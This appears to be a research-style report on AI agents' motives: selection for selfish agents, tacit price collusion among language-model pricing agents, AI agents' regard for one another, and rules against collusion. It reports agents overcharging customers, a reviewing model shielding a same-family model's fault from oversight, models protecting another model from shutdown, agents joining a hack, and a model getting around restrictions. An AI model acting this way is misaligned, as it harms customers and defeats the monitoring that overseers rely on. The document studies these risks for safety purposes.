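The effort formula shows why such questions matter. Suppose agent A values some large change to the world at 100, agent B values it at 0, and the effort required is 150. Neither agent makes the change, so watching them under those conditions would not reveal the difference. If a new tool reduces the effort to 10, A makes the change and B doesn't. To find out whether an agent is unambitious or only deterred by the effort, a developer has to test it, safely, with large gains that take little effort.

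Lu and colleagues treat their fitted weights as a compact summary of what the model did, and warn against reading them as its true internal preferences. GPT-4o's high guilt weight, for example, may reflect a fixed rule to cooperate.

### Selection for selfishness

Even a well-installed trait could disappear if agents with it lose out to others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to produce selfish AI agents, meaning agents that spread at others' expense, whether or not anyone intended them to. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of those that succeed. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armed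 forces to favour systems that get results with few ethical constraints.

A small advantage is enough to make selfish agents common if it lasts. Suppose 1% of agents are selfish and their numbers grow 10% faster than the rest in each product generation. The ratio of selfish agents to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after about 48 generations half of all agents are selfish. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 generations.

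The argument depends on selfish agents keeping their advantage. Suppose auditors catch and remove a fraction d of the selfish agents in each generation. With a 10% advantage, the ratio of selfish to unselfish agents is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) each generation, so it shrinks once d exceeds about 9%. With a 50% advantage, auditors would have to catch more than a third. Customers can have the same effect by abandoning agents that cheat them.

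Simulations of competing agents give mixed evidence. In a simulation by Fernandes and colleagues, selfish AI systems drove out those that cared equally about everyone. In the CoopEval simulation, where users also switched to whichever models earned more, cooperation rose almost to its maximum once contracts, mediators or repeated games were in place. Hendrycks recommends both shaping agents' motives and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on good motives alone, but it doesn't show that selfish agents win under every set of rules.

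### Would anyone sell a lazy AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that companies won't build lazy AI because it is less profitable. Penalising persistence in training would work against the tenacity that makes agents such as OpenAI's o1 valuable.

The objection is strong for hard tasks, where a customer pays for an agent that doesn't give up, but weaker for routine work. Computation costs money, and Anthropic and OpenAI already offer effort settings that let customers use less of it. Suppose a careful answer is worth 10 to a customer and costs 6 to produce, while a quick one is worth 8 and costs 1. The quick answer leaves a surplus of 7 for the customer and company to share, compared with 4 for the careful one.

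Persistence can also be expensive for the developer. OpenAI had to suspend internal access to its long-running model after the model got around restrictions. A company that expects such incidents has a financial reason to train an agent to stop at a boundary. But saving computation and avoiding scandals give it little reason to limit what the agent would do when nobody objects and the task takes little computation. Market pressure may well lead companies to build agents that do less work per task without limiting their ambitions.

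### A surface patch or a lasting trait

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training an AI to be lazy would change it only superficially, mainly because they think pushing hard towards a goal is the simpler way to plan. They expect the laziness to fade even if it were real at first and not just role-play.

The experiments partly support this. Tennant and colleagues' model learned the simpler of two policies that earned the same reward, and the selfish GPT-4o learned a common first move instead of a calculation. But in the first case the simpler policy was to cooperate unconditionally, and the more complicated one was to maximise. Training may favour simple solutions without always favouring aggressive ones.

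There is also evidence that trained traits can spread and persist. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model to show fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine and law, with criteria for judging whether a response showed the relevant trait. These conversations made up 5% of the data for a stage of reinforcement learning, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. They trained a comparison model on ordinary tasks alone, using the same amount of computation.

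The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that it had not trained on, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while 3 showed a significant decline. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model also improved on tests for deception and for cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. Its score on the programming test rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher is better), which is a large gain but still a low score.

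Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. Prompts designed to cause misbehaviour had less influence on the model trained with the trait data than on the other model, although it could still be steered towards good behaviour. They also fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which can make a model behave worse in unrelated areas. The model trained with the trait data lost less of its good behaviour. The researchers caution that they have not yet isolated the cause.

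These results count against the idea that training can produce only narrow habits that disappear under the first pressure. They are weaker evidence about laziness, because the fifteen traits did not include a dislike of effort, and a model can be honest and cautious while working very hard. The trait data was also present throughout that stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show how long the traits would last if developers removed the data and continued to reward success on difficult tasks. The models also could not redesign themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about models that can. To test their prediction more closely, researchers could train a model to stop early, continue training it with ordinary rewards for hard tasks, and measure at intervals whether it still declined large gains that took little effort.

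## When agents cooperate at other people's expense

Lu and colleagues gave their fine-tuned agents a pricing test in which the two sellers could help each other only by charging customers more. Most games that measure cooperation leave out this kind of harm, because their payoff tables list only the players.

### The prisoner's dilemma with customers

In this example, the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers. Cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Customers lose 4 points for each seller that charges the high price.

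| | Sellers' total | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| One does | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Neither does | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the sellers and the worst for everyone taken together.

Now give each seller an altruism weight w on the other seller's payoff and a weight v on the customers'. If the other seller charges the high price, matching it is worth 3 + 3w − 8v and undercutting is worth 5 − 4v. The seller therefore cooperates only if

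3w − 4v ≥ 2

If the other seller charges the low price, the condition is 4w − 4v ≥ 1.

| w | v | What the sellers do | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both charge the low price | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Both charge the high price | −8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | One charges each price | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | Both charge the low price | 0 |

Sellers that care about nobody and sellers that care equally about everyone charge the same price. Customers do worst when the sellers care only about each other.

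Equal weights also let an agent distinguish useful cooperation from collusion. Suppose outsiders lose h points for each cooperator, instead of 4. An agent with w = v = 1 then returns cooperation when 3 − h ≥ 2, or h ≤ 1, which is exactly when its cooperation does not lower the total for everyone. An agent with w = 1 and v = 0 cooperates however large h is.

Selfish sellers can still collude if they expect to meet again. With w = 0 and grim trigger, both keep the price high if the chance of another round is at least

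δ = (1 + 2v) / (2 − 2v)

This is 0.5 when v = 0, 0.67 when v = 0.1, and 1 when v = 0.25. When v is above 0.25, steady high prices are worth less to the sellers than competing. Until v reaches 0.375, they could still gain by taking turns to charge the high price, which harms customers half as much.

### Pricing agents that collude without being told to

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) looked for it among GPT-4 agents, using the market and the two prompts that Lu and colleagues later borrowed. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit and could see past prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did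 not mention collusion or retaliation.

Over 42 runs of 300 rounds, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that stressed profit led to near-monopoly profits and some prices above the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues tested that prompt again with GPT-5.2 in 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

These agents had instructions to pursue only their own firms' profit, so their collusion doesn't require any concern for each other and looks more like cooperation in a repeated game. The agents' written plans seldom mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 sentences that did were closer to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a single sentence. The agent charged more when the sentence was about avoiding price wars and less when it was about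 undercutting.

However, the agents did not closely follow the theory of repeated games. In theory, an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make collusion harder, because it acts like a lower δ. But the instruction barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with it and 1.689 without it.

An owner may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Several merchants could each ask that question, rely on the answer, and still overcharge their customers.

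Agents that can talk may reach open agreements. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reported on a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. The models began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, which helped customers.

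### How robust the collusion is

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market. Its agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt set each agent's patience by specifying how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
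| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Instructing the agents to be short-sighted removed the collusion here, perhaps because the instruction was stronger than the mild preference for early profits that Fish and colleagues tried. Pairing a large model with a smaller one had almost no effect. The large model set a high price and the small one followed.

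A market with several sellers is not always safe, though. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and tested inexpensive models from four companies. The models used little or no reasoning. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make compared with competing firms. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where sellers lose so many sales that both they and their customers are worse off.

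GPT-5 Nano was also far less cooperative than Anthropic's small Haiku models in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. Two models are too few to establish a link, but a high cooperation score could be a warning sign in an agent that sets prices.

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers either. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Gemini's position resembled that of an altruist among selfish agents, although nothing indicates that it was trying to help its rivals.

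The way a company connects a model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Other agents received summaries and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of prices with a probability for each. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the summaries may not be the cause. But an auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could miss the difference.

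### Concern for other AI agents

Sellers can collude while caring only about profit, but agents might also harm outsiders because they care about each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs of such concern in five models across seven simulated workplaces. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm another. In this report's terms, that is a positive w towards other AI agents.

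In one setting, an agent manages a second agent that is receiving abusive comments on its code. In another, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so a newcomer can't make progress unless the agent gives up some of its places. In a third, an agent designs an experiment on another model that might harm it, if models can be harmed.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time on average, and the other four models between 27% and 32%. The models differed widely in how they showed it. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted anyone but gave up the most places in the queue. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to offer practical help to a struggling peer, yet showed almost no concern for the subjects of experiments. Kimi K3 was the most likely to offer a peer emotional support.

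Claude and Gemini also treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the settings, the gaps were as large as 13 percentage points. One test swapped the models' names. Claude shared resources with GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. Claude rarely mentioned identity when explaining these choices, and usually justified sharing as efficient and refusing as staying focused on its task.

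Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only how much models appeared to care about other agents. A model might comfort another because people comfort each other in its training data, or share resources because it assumes that both have the same goal. Claude helped more when the other agent expressed greater distress and when helping required less sacrifice, as we would expect if its concern were real. But its behavior also changed with labels and the wording of the task, which suggests a shallower habit.

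### Helping each other or shielding each other

Cassel and colleagues see safety arguments on both sides. Regard could support useful cooperation that selfish agents would not achieve, and agents that fail to cooperate can cause harm through conflict or by each leaving a problem to the others. Agents may also behave more predictably when treated well.

The opposing argument is that if an agent treats oversight as a harm to another agent, it has a motive to stop developers from monitoring, correcting or shutting down that agent. The danger is greatest where one model checks another, because the check works only if the two do not team up.

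The same weights can describe a reviewing agent's decision. Suppose it finds a fault that will make users lose 10 points, and it counts the correction as a loss of 3 to the agent responsible. It reports the fault if 10v is greater than 3w. With v = 0.2, 10v is 2, so it reports an agent that it weights at 0.5 (3w = 1.5) but protects a member of its own family that it weights at 1 (3w = 3). A bias that only affects politeness in one setting could therefore determine whether a fault is reported in another.

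The evidence for this danger is incomplete. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, but they say nobody has shown that welfare regard leads current models to collude. In their own tests, no model secretly sabotaged the research, and models almost never refused the experiments that the researchers considered most valuable for safety. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that a general inclination to help peers contributed to OpenAI agents joining a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the agents' underlying motive is unclear. Cassel and colleagues note that agents might regard a group as a single self. Helping the group would then be selfish, and lowering the agents' concern for others would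 not prevent it.

### Giving customers a weight

A designer could write v into the agent's objective. In the two-seller pricing market, let v be the weight on customers' gain from trade, measured in money. If both sellers have the same weights, the equilibrium price p satisfies

4 × (p − 1) × (1 − (1 + w) × s) = 1 − v

where s is each seller's share of potential customers and each unit costs 1 to supply. With v = 0, this is the homo moralis pricing formula with w in place of κ.

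| | v = 0 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| w = 1 | 1.93 | 1.76 | 1.00 |

If the sellers care fully about each other, their concern for customers, v, must reach about 0.89 just to bring the price back to the 1.47 that selfish sellers would charge.

The owner bears the main loss, because at v = 1 the agent sells at cost and makes no profit. Few companies would choose that value voluntarily. The agent also has to estimate a loss that doesn't appear in its sales figures, and the designer has to add up that loss correctly. If 1,000 customers together lose 8 points and the program averages their losses instead of adding them, the agent counts a loss of only 0.008 and, with w = v = 1, would collude in the game above.

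### Limiting concern for other agents

Developers could also train agents to give other AI agents no weight. A reviewer with w = 0 reports every fault that harms users, provided it gives users some weight. But two such agents lose the benefits of cooperation even when no outsider is at risk, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Setting w to zero also doesn't stop agents from colluding for profit, as the GPT-4 sellers showed.

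Agents that favor their own model family can harm the people other agents represent. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers less credit to customers whose agents come from another model family. A lender's agent that ignored other agents could also treat those customers badly, so the designer would have to separate the interests of an agent from those of the person it represents. If AI systems turn out to have welfare, which is contested, agents without regard for each other could also treat each other badly.

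Hiding the names of model families is a more limited measure. In the resource-sharing test, Claude's behaviour depended on the label and did not change significantly with the underlying model. But hiding the labels would also remove information that might legitimately help agents decide whom to trust.

### Relying on rules

A rule can make sellers pay for the harm they cause, whatever their motives. Suppose every high price is fined 4, which equals the customers' loss. Two selfish sellers then get 3 − 4 = −1 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if they compete. They also earn less by taking turns than by competing. The fine even deters sellers with w = 1 and v = 0. Against a high-priced rival, such a seller values matching the price at −2 and undercutting at 1. If the regulator detects only a quarter of high prices, the fine has to be 16 to average 4 per high price.

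*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared rules in the two-seller market using DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows results for the prompt that stresses profit. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Measure | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
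| Penalty that grows with persistent overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The penalty worked even though the agents did not know the rule and saw only their reduced profits. The third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator would have to create a real business to use this method. Garra ran each version only seven times with one model, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that enforcing rules while the agents were running reduced collusion more than forbidding it in the prompt. The sellers in that experiment could collude by dividing the market between them.

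Rules protect only against harms that someone has defined and can detect. Garra calculated the penalty from the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate from the market. If the regulator mistook the unregulated agents' average price of 1.73 for the competitive price, agents charging that much would pay no penalty. Setting a benchmark for how much AI agents should help each other would be even harder, because the same help can rescue a stalled project or conceal a fault.
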